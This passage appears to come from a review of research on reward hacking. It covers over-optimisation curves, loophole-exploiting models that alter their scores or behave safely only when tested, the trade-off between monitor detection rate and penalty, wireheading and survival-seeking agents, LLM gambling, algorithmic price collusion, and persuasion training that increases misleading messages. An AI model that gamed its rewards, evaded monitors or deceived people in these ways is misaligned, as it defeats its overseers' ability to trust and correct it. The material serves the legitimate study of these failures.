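Developers sometimes reset the reference during training, so that the penalty measures distance from a recent version of the model. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) shows that this weakens the restraint in the kind of model behind many image generators. If each round reaches its best policy, k rounds at strength β produce the same policy as one round at β/k. Five rounds at β = 0.5 would take the shortcut to 71%, as would one round at β = 0.1.

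*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking* (2026) tested this prediction on language models. The reward model's scores roughly matched the formula, but the true reward was significantly higher with resets than in a single long run. The paper's explanation is that the formula describes only where training ends, while the path the model takes to get there also affects what it learns. Resets may therefore be less dangerous than the formula suggests.

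### Over-optimisation curves

Training against a learned reward model usually produces a real improvement at first. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how long that improvement lasts. Human judgments were too expensive to collect in the quantities needed, so they used one large reward model, the *gold* model, in place of human raters. They trained smaller proxy reward models on the gold model's labels, then optimised GPT-3 models against these proxies, either by reinforcement learning or by *best-of-n*, which means generating n answers and keeping the one the proxy scores highest.

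The gold score rose, reached a peak and then fell, while the proxy score continued to rise. If d is the square root of the distance from the starting policy, these formulas fit the gold score:

best-of-n: d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: d(a − b·log d)

Here a sets how fast the answers improve at first, and b sets how fast the proxy's errors reduce that improvement. With the invented values a = 1 and b = 0.2, the best-of-n score peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5 and returns to zero when d is 5. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results for n up to 60,000.

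Random error in the proxy can't easily explain the fall in the gold score. If the proxy were the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance, the gold score would rise half as much as the proxy instead of falling. So the proxy's errors must have been systematic, such as overrating answers unlike any in the reward model's training data.

Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results. Larger language models gained less from the training, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same distance from the starting policy as those of smaller models, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. In the traffic experiments of Pan and colleagues, by contrast, larger agents did worse. Ability may matter most when it makes a new kind of behaviour possible, such as parking on the ramp. Gao and colleagues also found that penalising distance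 from the starting policy had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training earlier, though they warned that other training settings could change this.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar curve in methods that train directly on people's choices, so the problem persists even without a separate reward model.

More recent work has tied the safe distance to the amount of data. In Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, the best achievable gain is roughly proportional to

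√(min(log M, K))

where M is the number of comparisons behind the proxy and K is the permitted distance from the starting policy. Increasing K beyond about log M brings no further benefit and risks over-optimisation. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons. It also implies that data is an expensive remedy: going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the attainable gain by only about a quarter.

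True quality doesn't always fall later in training either. When Wang, Du and colleagues trained models of 1 to 2 billion parameters for 600 steps with a light penalty, quality levelled off. Even so, 41% to 66% of the final gain in proxy reward did not reflect better quality. In one run this share rose from 7% at step 50 to 39% at step 600, so nearly all the reward gained after the plateau came without any improvement in quality.

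The models learned different habits from different proxies. One reward model gave higher scores to confident detail, and the other to signs of diligence, such as advice on where to look something up. Wang, Du and colleagues asked the trained models about studies, laws and towns that don't exist. Models trained on the first proxy invented details in 97% to 100% of cases, compared with 83% to 95% before training, so reward strengthened an existing habit. Models trained on the second proxy invented details in only 17% to 30% of cases, but they left 67% to 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, compared with 10% to 21% before training. A third habit, following a wrong answer that the user had suggested, hardly changed, because neither proxy rewarded it more. Similarly, in the coding example, a shortcut doesn't become more common when it earns the same reward as honest work.

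### Training in environments with loopholes

Developers can at least look for the falling curve. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, reports experiments in which ordinary performance measures often showed nothing wrong. The researchers built four "vulnerability games", training environments with loopholes that the instructions don't mention. One rewards a model for behaving safely only in situations that look like tests. Another uses an automatic text metric that a model can satisfy by copying. The third lets the model alter its score. In the fourth, the model rates its own answers and can gain by overstating how many are right.

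Models often learned to exploit these loopholes, sometimes while their scores on the intended task stayed the same or improved. This can happen when a shortcut earns extra reward on top of the intended work instead of replacing that work, a case the coding example doesn't cover.

The researchers also trained other models to imitate one that had learned to exploit the loopholes, and those models picked up its habits. This supports the worry that merging specialist models can pass on habits that one of them learned through reward. In several cases, a habit was harder to remove when a model had learned it through reward rather than by imitation. The habits carried over to other tasks only in limited ways, and how far cheating can spread to unrelated misconduct is a separate question.

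In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of cheating in the changes to a model's weights. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, once with a loophole and once without. In each run, they extracted the main direction in which each part of the network had moved from its starting weights, and measured how similar that direction was at steps 20 and 80, with 1 meaning identical. The similarity averaged about 0.8 in the clean run and was about 0.2 lower in the cheating run.

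Their remedy starts by training briefly on clean examples, from which they calculate a few trusted directions. During reinforcement learning, they discard the part of each update that falls outside those directions. The three versions of the remedy kept one, five or ten directions. The table gives the true reward, measured with the loophole closed.

| Method | Highest | After one pass through the data | After two passes |
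|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.00 |
| Gradient regularisation | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| Trusted directions (range over three versions) | 0.522–0.541 | 0.516–0.532 | 0.510–0.529 |

With the remedy, the model kept nearly all it had learned, whereas without it the model ended up unable to earn any true reward. Its highest score with the remedy was only slightly better than the one ordinary training had briefly reached. Gradient regularisation, which discourages sharp, unstable updates, delayed the failure but didn't prevent it. Deng and colleagues call their study preliminary, and it covers one model and one type of loophole. The difference in direction doesn't show that turning away caused the cheating, since learning any new behaviour might turn the updates. The remedy's success is better evidence for that, but the remedy requires clean examples. Keeping more directions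 also gave the model more freedom to learn, including to learn the shortcut.

### When a violation pays

If developers can't close a loophole, they can penalise its use. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyses an agent that earns reward for completing a mission and loses reward when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. In the simplest case, breaking the rule pays when

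gain from the violation > probability of detection × penalty

Suppose a violation adds 0.3 to the reward and the penalty is 2. If the monitor catches 10% of violations, the expected penalty is 0.2, and the agent gains an average of 0.1 by breaking the rule. If it catches 20%, the expected penalty is 0.4 and the agent loses an average of 0.1. The incentive reverses at 15%. By the earlier formula, the odds of a violation grow by about 11% per update in the first case and shrink by about 10% in the second.

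Training reinforces whatever earns more reward on average over many attempts, so the agent doesn't need to make this calculation itself. Baum concludes that training can lead an agent to treat safety rules as obstacles instead of as evidence of what its designers want. By a similar argument, training can favour reasoning that reaches a convenient conclusion, even when nobody scores the reasoning. Baum offers this as an explanation of the Hugging Face incident, in which an AI model carried out an unauthorised cyberattack despite safety instructions that it appeared to understand. The analysis makes that explanation plausible, but an argument about incentives can't establish what caused a particular attack.

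Wang, Du and colleagues found that frequent audits with small penalties worked better than rare audits with large ones, although by the inequality doubling the penalty does as much good as doubling the detection rate. They audited a random sample of answers by replacing the proxy's score with the gold score, and penalised those that the proxy had overrated. As they varied the audit rate, they changed the size of the penalty so that the product of the two stayed constant. Other AI models then compared the trained model's answers with those it gave before training. Without audits, the trained model won 66.6% of comparisons. Auditing 2% of answers with large penalties raised this only to 67.2%, while auditing 20% with penalties a tenth as large raised it to 71.4%. Rare, large penalties made the training signal erratic because a few answers dominated each update. More frequent audits also put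 more of the gold score into training, but auditing 5% of answers without penalties raised the win rate only to 68.0%, so the penalties probably accounted for much of the improvement.

These experiments set the audit rate in advance. A real monitor's detection rate can change as the agent learns, and Baum argues that more training can lower it. In the example, if detection fell from 20% to 12%, the expected penalty would drop from 0.4 to 0.24, and further training would start to strengthen the violation instead of suppressing it. Separate training in good behaviour may not help if the agent learns to follow the rules only in situations that resemble that training.

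## Compulsive and addiction-like behaviour

The boat that circled for points had learned correctly from its reward function, and a better one would have stopped the circling. Learning itself can also go wrong if something keeps raising the agent's estimate of a reward after the agent has had plenty of experience with it. Redish (2004), in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry*, proposed that addictive drugs have this effect on the brain. His model shows how a reward learner could come to give up larger rewards for a smaller one.

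### A prediction error that never reaches zero

Normally the prediction error shrinks to zero as an animal learns what to expect. The brain cells that release dopamine behave much like this error signal. They fire in a burst at an unexpected reward, but once the animal has learned that a cue predicts the reward, they fire at the cue instead. Cocaine raises dopamine chemically, so the surge comes whether or not the animal expected the drug. Redish treated the surge as extra prediction error that learning can't cancel. Leaving out delays and later rewards, his equation is

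δ = max(R − V + D, D)

where δ is the prediction error, R is the drug's ordinary reward, V is the current value estimate and D is the size of the surge. The "max" means that the error never falls below D, however high V has climbed.

Suppose R = 1, D = 0.2 and the step size α is 0.1, with V starting at zero. The first error is 1.2, which raises V to 0.12. V passes 1 on the 18th trial, when it reaches 1.02. From then on R − V is negative, so the error stays at 0.2 and V rises by 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 on every trial, without limit. For a food reward of the same size, D is zero and V settles at the true value, 1.

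| Trials | Estimated value of food | Estimated value of drug |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.78 |
| 18 | 0.85 | 1.02 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 1.66 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 2.66 |
| 500 | 1.00 | 10.66 |

The estimate grows without limit only because of the "max". Without it, the error would be R + D − V, so the estimate would level off at 1.2, and the drug would have the same effect as a slightly larger meal.

In Redish's simulations, the surge was much smaller, at 0.025 compared with a reward of 1. The simulated agent chose the drug more often as it gained experience, although a large enough alternative reward could still lead it to choose that instead. Higher costs also reduced drug-taking, but only about half as steeply as they reduced the pursuit of natural rewards. The model therefore predicts that paying people to abstain, as some treatment programmes do with vouchers, should work best early on, before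 the drug's estimated value has grown.

Redish thought it "highly unlikely" that value grows without limit in animals, because the brain compensates for repeated doses. He tried a version of the model in which each dose weakened the effect of dopamine by 1%. Values then stayed finite, and the agent behaved much the same way.

### The blocking experiments

Redish's model can be tested using an effect psychologists call *blocking*. If an animal has learned that a tone predicts food, and a light then starts to appear with the tone, the animal learns little about the light. The usual explanation is that the animal already expects the food, so there is no error to learn from. In the model, a drug always produces an error of at least D, so if the reward is a drug, the animal should learn about the light as well.

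Panlilio, Thorndike and Schindler tested this with cocaine in 2007 and found blocking, contrary to the prediction. Marks, Kearns and colleagues tested another of the model's predictions in *Learning that a cocaine reward is smaller than expected* (2010). They trained rats to press two levers for equal doses of cocaine, then removed one lever and made the other deliver smaller doses. If every dose adds value, the remaining lever should have become more attractive, but the results didn't fit this.

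Redish (2021), in *Addiction from a Computational Perspective*, accepts that both results went against the model. He suggests that the model may apply only to a minority of animals, because most that take a drug don't lose control over it. His main evidence comes from Jaffe and colleagues, who tested 134 rats with food or nicotine in *The Absence of blocking in nicotine high-responders as a possible factor* (2014). By Redish's account, all the rats showed blocking with food and most showed it with nicotine, but those that responded most strongly to nicotine did not. The study's abstract is less specific. It reports a significant blocking effect in the food group (59% of lever presses went to the blocked cue, against 69% for an unblocked one) and no significant effect in the nicotine group, which is weaker evidence than showing that nicotine prevents blocking.

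The model also predicted, more accurately, that a trained animal would show two surges of dopamine, one at the cue and one at the drug. Researchers later observed both, though in different parts of the same brain region.

A drug may also have more than one value to the animal. Redish describes experiments in which rats would press a lever many more times for cocaine than for saccharin, a sweetener, yet chose saccharin when both levers were available. He takes this to mean that different decision systems in the brain value the drug differently. *Imbalanced Decision Hierarchy in Addicts Emerging from Drug-Hijacked Dopamine Spiraling Circuit* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2013) presents a similar model with several levels, from abstract plans down to motor habits, each of which learns partly from the one above. The drug adds a fixed amount at each step down, so its estimated value eventually stops growing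 at every level but ends up highest in the habits. When a strong punishment followed the drug in simulation, the drug's value became negative at the top level but stayed positive at the bottom. This could explain why people keep taking a drug they say they want to give up. The model produces compulsion without the drug's value growing for ever, so it also allows blocking after long training.

The original model does not easily explain gambling, because there is no drug to supply D. *Disordered gambling* (2014) points out that the model seems to make drugs uniquely addictive. Redish and colleagues later proposed a separate mechanism for gambling, in which a win raises the value of a bet, but a loss leads the gambler to reclassify the situation ("that machine was different") instead of lowering the value. Artificial agents don't take drugs either, but a programmer could reproduce the fault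 Redish described by writing a faulty update rule. An agent with a sound update rule can also get stuck in compulsive behaviour if it gains control of its own reward.

### Wireheading and the delusion box

In 1954 the psychologists James Olds and Peter Milner reported that animals would work to electrically stimulate certain sites in their own brains. In such experiments, animals often passed up other rewards for this stimulation. In later studies of people, the sites they stimulated most were not always the ones they found most pleasant. Writers on AI call the corresponding behaviour in artificial agents *wireheading*, a form of reward tampering in which an agent stimulates its own reward channel instead of doing the task.

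In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) imagine a *delusion box*, a device between the world and an agent's sensors that can replace what the sensors report with anything the agent chooses. They ask whether four kinds of ideal agent would use it.

A reinforcement learner would. Suppose reward per step lies between 0 and 1, and the agent thinks there is a probability P that it has such a box. If it tries to use the box, it gets 1 per step when the box exists and, at worst, nothing when it doesn't. If it ignores the box, it gets its ordinary reward r when the box exists and, at best, 1 when it doesn't. Using the box is then certain to be better when

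P > P·r + (1 − P), or P > 1/(2 − r)

With an ordinary reward of 0.5, the agent uses the box once it is two-thirds sure that the box exists. With an ordinary reward of 0.9, it needs to be 91% sure. Both figures are upper limits, because the calculation makes the worst assumptions about using the box and the best about ignoring it.

An agent with a fixed goal would also use the box if it judges success by what it observes, because it can feed itself the observations that count as success. An agent that tries to predict its inputs correctly would use the box too, because it can make those inputs trivially predictable. An agent that seeks knowledge of its environment would not, because the box only gives back what the agent put in, so the agent learns nothing from it about the world outside.

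Ring and Orseau compare the reinforcement learner's use of the box with human drug use, but note that this agent can still reason and receive information from the world. They consider the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents closer to the human case, because those agents have to blind themselves.

Ring and Orseau show that a deluded agent, which otherwise has no further interest in the world, has reward to protect when something in the environment can damage its code. Under certain conditions, the best behaviour for a reinforcement learner with a delusion box is exactly that of an agent whose only aim is to survive. For the goal-seeking agent, they list hiding, eliminating threats and negotiating as possible ways to reach safety. A self-absorbed agent could therefore become antisocial, although the argument doesn't show how likely that is.

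The argument applies to agents that predict the consequences of their actions and score those consequences by their own inputs. It also assumes that the agent has learned about the box and has unlimited computing power. In *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, Everitt and Hutter (2018) warn against drawing strong conclusions about practical systems from results for ideal agents, though they expect agents to come closer to the ideal as they become more intelligent. They also distinguish *model-based* agents, which plan with an explicit model of the world, from *model-free* agents, which only learn how much reward to expect from each action. A model-based thermostat could work out in advance that warming its own sensor would increase its reward. A model-free one would probably have to discover this by chance, and ordinary updates would then strengthen the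 behaviour like any other shortcut.

Training an agent with reward also does not guarantee that it will pursue reward. The coin agent from the earlier video-game experiment had learned to run to the end of the level, and there is no particular reason to think it would have entered a delusion box on the way. Some language models do tamper with their rewards, but this alone does not show that they are pursuing reward.

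To prevent wireheading, Bill Hibbard proposes in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* that an agent score its model of the world instead of its inputs. An agent that wants the bedrooms warm would then have no reason to warm just a sensor, because its model would still show the bedrooms as cold. Hibbard acknowledges that the model has to be accurate, giving the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer, but he argues that an agent with such a poor model would fail in simpler ways long before wireheading mattered.

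### Language models that lose their balance

An agent with a delusion box neglects everything else because doing so earns it more reward, but language models sometimes fixate on one quantity even when this lowers their reward. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2026) tested two small language models released in 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, on simple numerical games that require balance. At each step, the model received the rules, the full history of the game and its latest rewards, and replied with one or two whole numbers. Each model played every game 10 times, for 100 steps each time. The "rewards" were text in the prompt, and the models' weights never changed.

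In the first game, each model had to keep one bodily quantity near a target despite random fluctuations. It earned a point for each unit it consumed, but lost ten points per step for each unit of deviation once the quantity was more than ten units from the target. Both models mostly succeeded. With two such quantities to manage at once, both models sometimes drove one far above its target while keeping the other near its own. The quantities were independent, so a model could have treated the task as two copies of the game it already played well.

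The worst published run came from GPT-4o mini. Its consumption of the second resource began to rise at step 8, and from step 31 the model took 15 units, then 20, then 25, with occasional pauses. By step 99 it was taking 325 units, and the quantity was 10,984 above its target. Under the game's rules, the model earned 325 points for that step's consumption and lost 109,840 for the excess.

In another game, the model could divide up to ten units between two totals at each step. Each unit earned less as its total grew, and the model was penalised for letting the totals drift apart. Claude 3.5 Haiku began one run by dividing its units fairly evenly, but from step 11 until the end it put all ten into the first total. It finished with totals of 1,076 and 154. Its last ten units earned about 0.9 points, but would have earned about 6.3 in the second total. By then, the imbalance penalty had reached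 460 points per step. Adding a sentence to the prompt about the benefits of balance improved results but did not eliminate the failure. Even with that hint, GPT-4o mini was putting everything into a single total by step 6 in one run.

In the fourth game, the models harvested a crop that regrows, and their failures were milder. Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to take too much, which slowed regrowth, while GPT-4o mini tended to take too little. At the end of one run, GPT-4o mini was still cycling through harvests of 2, 3 and 4, although the crop was at its maximum size and would have supported a harvest of 5 every time.

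Pihlakas and Kuriakose don't report how often the models failed, because they wanted to catalogue kinds of failure rather than rank models. Some runs went well for all 100 steps, and many others did for tens of steps before problems began. In the published runs with two bodily quantities, runaway consumption started at steps 8, 42 and 67. The models still had plenty of room for the run's history at those points, so they hadn't run out of memory.

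The researchers offer four possible explanations:

- The models may copy the pattern of their own recent answers instead of responding to the current state.
- They may fall back on "more is better" when uncertain, perhaps because that usually holds in reinforcement learning.
- Training may have rewarded them for a plain sum of several qualities, so that a high score on one could make up for neglect of another.
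- Long, repetitive tasks may gradually push a model's internal activity into an unusual state.

Reward training would be at fault in the third explanation and possibly in the second, but the first needs only a tendency to continue patterns, which a model can learn from predicting text. The runaway numbers favour the first explanation, because they look more like sequences the model was continuing than attempts to maximise anything. In the worst run, consumption was still rising by fives at the end (310, 315, 320, 325), although supplies were unlimited and a model trying to maximise consumption could have asked for thousands at once. In the game with two totals, the amount GPT-4o mini gave the first total fell just as regularly, from 5 units to 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. Pihlakas and Kuriakose don't claim to have found the mechanism. They suggest training with rewards that flatten out or turn negative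 in excess, as homeostatic rewards do.

### Language models at the slot machine

Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, gave language models a simulated slot machine and a starting balance of $100. Each bet had a 30% chance of paying three times the stake, so the player lost 10% of each bet on average and did best by not playing. Six models, including GPT-4.1-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), each played 3,200 games under varied prompts. The paper uses "addiction-like" for behaviour that resembles clinical signs of problem gambling, such as chasing losses, and does not claim that the models feel craving.

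When every bet was fixed at $10, the models went bankrupt in 0% to 3.1% of games. When they could bet anything from $5 to $100, they went bankrupt in 5% to 72% of games, with Llama highest. The models also raised their stakes after losing. When they could vary their bets, the share of their balance that they bet rose by an average of 58% after one loss. With fixed bets it rose by 10%, which is close to what the smaller balance alone would produce, since a $10 bet is 10% of $100 but 11% of $90.

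The bankruptcies might have happened because the models were allowed to place bigger bets, so Lee and colleagues compared a fixed stake with a free choice of any stake up to the same maximum. Free choice still led to more bankruptcies, on average across three models, at every maximum they tried. They then gave Llama one extra freedom at a time.

| Betting rule | Games ending in bankruptcy |
|---|---|
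| Stake fixed at $70 | 2% |
| Llama picks a stake once, up to $70 | 5% |
| Llama picks a new stake each round, up to $70 | 85% |
| Llama picks a new stake each round, up to $100 | 80% |

Llama went broke much more often when it could change its stake after a loss, which fits loss-chasing. But it also played for much longer under that rule, about 16 rounds, whereas with a fixed stake it usually stopped at its first loss. Playing a losing game for longer makes going broke more likely. In a related comparison, many fixed-stake games ended before the model had placed any bet. Part of the difference therefore comes from willingness to play, which the experiment doesn't fully separate from reckless betting.

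A second game offered a choice between a safe exit and three losing gambles. Prompts that encouraged a model to set its own target raised the bankruptcy rate from about 19% to 36%. Models given these prompts also raised their target during play in nearly half of games, compared with 11% to 17% otherwise. Telling models to maximise the final reward made no clear difference in this game. In the slot-machine game, explicitly telling models to maximise expected value narrowed the gap between fixed and free betting. These results don't fit the simple explanation that asking for more reward makes models reckless.

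Lee and colleagues also examined the internal activity of Llama and Gemma 2, the two models whose weights were public. They calculated the average difference in activity between rounds with unusually bold bets and rounds with unusually cautious ones. Adding this difference to a model's activity made the model bet more, and removing it made the model bet less. The internal pattern that best predicted how aggressively a model would bet had no such effect when the researchers added it. This is good evidence that something inside the models influences the size of their bets, but it doesn't show how it arose.

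The comparison with addiction is limited. In Redish's model, each dose changes what the animal has learned, and the habit grows over hundreds of trials. The language models' weights were fixed, and nothing carried over from one game to the next. The loss-chasing must have come from the prompt or from something already in the model. It might have come from reward, or from imitating the many gamblers in human writing who chase their losses. Neither Lee and colleagues nor Pihlakas and Kuriakose tested a model before and after its reinforcement learning, so their results can't show which.

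## Aggression, collusion and deception among competing agents

A language model that gambles away its balance in a simulated casino lowers only its own score, but agents that share a market or a codebase can also harm one another and the people around them. This can happen even if every agent's reward measures exactly what its owner wants.

Suppose two companies each run a fishing agent on the same lake. Each company wants fish and rewards its agent for every tonne it lands, so neither reward is misspecified. Every day, each agent either limits its catch or takes all it can.

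| | Other agent restrains | Other agent grabs |
|---|---|---|
| **This agent restrains** | 3 each | 0 for this agent, 4 for the other |
| **This agent grabs** | 4 for this agent, 0 for the other | 1 each |

Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Both agents do better if both restrain themselves than if both grab. But whatever the other agent does, an agent gets one tonne more by grabbing. It gets 4 tonnes instead of 3 if the other restrains itself, and 1 instead of 0 if the other grabs.

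### Why independent learners end up grabbing

Independent learners treat each other as part of the environment, and each one updates only on its own reward. Under the natural policy gradient used earlier for the coding agent, a constant advantage of one tonne multiplies the odds of grabbing by e, or about 2.72, at every update. If both agents start by grabbing 1% of the time, this happens:

| Updates | Days on which each agent grabs | Average catch per agent |
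|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 2.98 |
| 2 | 7% | 2.86 |
| 4 | 36% | 2.29 |
| 6 | 80% | 1.39 |
| 8 | 97% | 1.06 |

In the coding example, average reward rose while the real work got worse. Here the reward itself falls by almost two-thirds, even though every update makes the action that earned more at the time more likely. Neither agent can reverse this alone, because it gets a tonne less if it holds back while the other keeps grabbing.

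Many experiments on this problem use Q-learning, in which an agent keeps a value estimate for each action in each state and usually picks the action with the highest estimate. *Learned Collusion* (2023) describes how two such agents fall into long "defection traps". When one agent mostly grabs, the other gets poor results from its occasional attempts at restraint, which reinforces its estimate that grabbing is better. The agents sometimes escape, and did so fairly often with the settings in that paper. In *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022), Q-learners settled on mutual grabbing only when mutual restraint brought little more reward. When restraint brought larger gains, they switched back and forth between the two.

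Memory also changes the incentives. Suppose one agent restrains itself until the other grabs, then grabs every day afterwards. With a discount factor of 0.9, the other agent gets a discounted total of 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30 tonnes if it always restrains itself. If it grabs, it gets 4 tonnes on the first day and 1 a day afterwards, for a discounted total of 13. *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) proves that Q-learners that remember the previous round can, under certain conditions, move from always grabbing to a rule called Pavlov. An agent following this rule restrains itself if both agents made the same choice in the previous round and grabs otherwise, so two such agents keep restraining themselves.

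### Gathering and Wolfpack

Restraint is a single choice in the table above, but in most real situations an agent has to carry it out over many steps, and may find it harder or easier to learn than grabbing. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues studied this with two small games in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017). They train cooperative and uncooperative policies, play them against each other, and enter the average returns in a similar payoff table. The game is a *sequential social dilemma* if it meets two conditions. Mutual cooperation must give a higher return than mutual defection, being exploited, or taking turns at exploiting each other. There must also be a reason to defect, which can be greed (exploiting a cooperator gives the highest return) or fear (cooperating with a defector gives the lowest).

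In the game Gathering, two agents earn one point for each apple they collect, and the apples grow back after a delay. The agents can also fire a beam, and an agent hit twice disappears from the game for a while. Removing a rival earns no points, but it leaves the shooter alone with the apples. After 40 million steps of training, agents fired more often in games where apples grew back slowly or where removed agents stayed out longer. When apples grew back faster than one agent could collect them, the agents had no reason to shoot and didn't learn to.

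In Wolfpack, two wolves chase prey, and both get a reward if they are close together when one of them catches it. The wolves hunted together more when the bonus for joint captures was larger, and when they could be farther apart and still count as "close". Some wolves met first and hunted together, while others found the prey and waited for their partner.

Leibo and colleagues also varied how the agents learned. Agents that gave more weight to future rewards defected more in both games. In Gathering, this is probably because the benefit of removing a rival comes later. Agents that learned from a larger store of past experience defected less. Larger neural networks made agents more aggressive in Gathering but more cooperative in Wolfpack. According to the researchers, the extra capacity helped agents learn the harder behaviour in each game, since aiming a beam at a moving rival is harder than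 picking apples, and hunting together is harder than hunting alone. The result therefore gives no general reason to expect more capable agents to be more aggressive.

These networks had two hidden layers of 32 units each and started with no information about people. Language models learn first from human writing, which might make them more cooperative, but ordinary reward training seems to undo this. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models with cooperative tendencies became opportunistic when trained on social dilemmas with reinforcement learning, and that they could exploit even advanced models. A training method that accounts for how the other agent learns produced higher joint payoffs in three two-player games without leaving the models open to exploitation. Developers could also change the reward so that an agent gains when others do well.

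### Pricing algorithms that keep prices high

Restraint between two agents can be bad for everyone else. When agents set prices for competing shops, for example, customers want them to undercut each other. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) simulated two firms that repeatedly chose from 15 prices. Each firm used a Q-learner that took both firms' previous prices as input and received that firm's profit as reward. The agents couldn't communicate, and nobody told them to cooperate.

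The agents' profits rose 70% to 90% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level, depending on the learning settings. In the main experiment, they rose 85% of the way with two firms, 64% with three and 56% with four. The agents needed about 850,000 rounds to settle at typical settings. Agents that had no memory, or gave little weight to future profit, set almost competitive prices.

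Calvano and colleagues tested what kept prices high by forcing one trained agent to cut its price for a single round. The rival then cut its own price, and both usually returned to the old level within five to seven rounds. The forced cut lost money for the agent that made it in more than 95% of cases. The researchers concluded that the agents had learned to punish undercutting, a behaviour that distinguishes collusion from prices that are high for other reasons.

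Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs of agents. They confirmed the high prices and the response to a price cut, but dispute that this response is punishment. When they forced an agent to raise its price, the rival lowered its own price and then restored it, just as it did after a price cut. In nine out of ten pairs, the two policies led back to the same prices from every possible starting point, so the return after a price cut doesn't show that the agents were responding to undercutting in particular. A deviation calculated exactly against the rival's fixed policy would have raised an agent's profit by 17.5% on average. By this account, prices stay high because the agents stop exploring before they learn that cutting them could be profitable.

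The two studies differ on how well the agents play. Calvano and colleagues found that in about half of the runs in their main experiment, neither agent could do better against the other's policy. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found this in only one pair of 1,024, but they trained most of their agents for a fixed time instead of waiting for them to settle. When they retrained five pairs under the original stopping rule, the best deviation still gained 10.4%, though this is a small sample. Calvano and colleagues also observed that after a small forced price cut, both agents dropped their prices even further before recovering, which fits punishment better.

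Whether the behaviour survives a change of rival matters more to customers. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso matched agents from different pairs and switched learning off, 80% of the price increase disappeared. Calvano and colleagues had found that rematched agents can coordinate again if they keep learning, but this takes tens of thousands of rounds at real prices. Giving the agents 200 possible prices instead of 15, with the same amount of training, also cut the increase to about a third.

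Other changes to the simulated market have mixed effects. In *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026), irregular update times weakened collusion, and the paper suggests that concern about collusion may be exaggerated for many markets. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) found that newer methods based on neural networks could learn to collude faster than Q-learners, but only in some runs. *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners* (2026) identifies a way for agents to reach cooperation while they are still exploring. Real pricing software might never stop exploring, because demand keeps changing.

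Some evidence of collusion between pricing algorithms comes from real markets. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) cites a study of German petrol stations, where profit margins rose after both stations in a local pair adopted pricing software but not when only one did. Collusion would produce this pattern, but the margins alone can't show whether the software had learned to punish price cuts or had never tried cutting prices.

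### Language models as sellers

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, put copies of the language model DeepSeek-R1 in a similar market. Two patient sellers, whose prompts told them to maximise long-term profit, settled on prices about 22% above the competitive level. Prices were 10% above that level when one seller pursued only immediate profit, and 7% above it when one had less data about its rival's prices. With three patient sellers, prices were 36% above the competitive level, but with four they were 11% above it and with five only 3%. Pairing a large version of the model with a smaller one changed little, because the smaller one followed the larger one's lead.

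Some lessons from the simpler simulations therefore apply to language models, including the importance of patience and, with four or five sellers, the number of competitors. The cause may be different, because the language models' weights didn't change during these games and their training data may have included textbook accounts of price wars, whereas a Q-learner learns only from its own profits. Instructions also matter. Keppo and colleagues found that prompts telling a model to avoid collusion had an effect. In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) found that a warning lowered prices only part of the way to the competitive level. Deducting the expected legal damages from the sellers' profits brought prices close to that level, and adding a competitor that priced at random lowered them most.

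### Moloch's Bargain

Sellers can also compete through what they tell their customers. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts about real products, candidates and news articles. Each model wrote two messages for each subject, and GPT-4o mini, playing 20 different people, commented on both and chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model to imitate the winning message and, in a second version, to predict the comments as well. This is a simple form of learning from reward, in which a winning message earns a reward of one and a losing message earns zero.

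The models' prompts included an instruction to stay truthful. Another model, GPT-4o, then checked the messages against the source material, and people checked a sample of its judgments. The table shows the results for the second version of the method.

| Task | Model | Wins against its untrained version | False or misleading before | False or misleading after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
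| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

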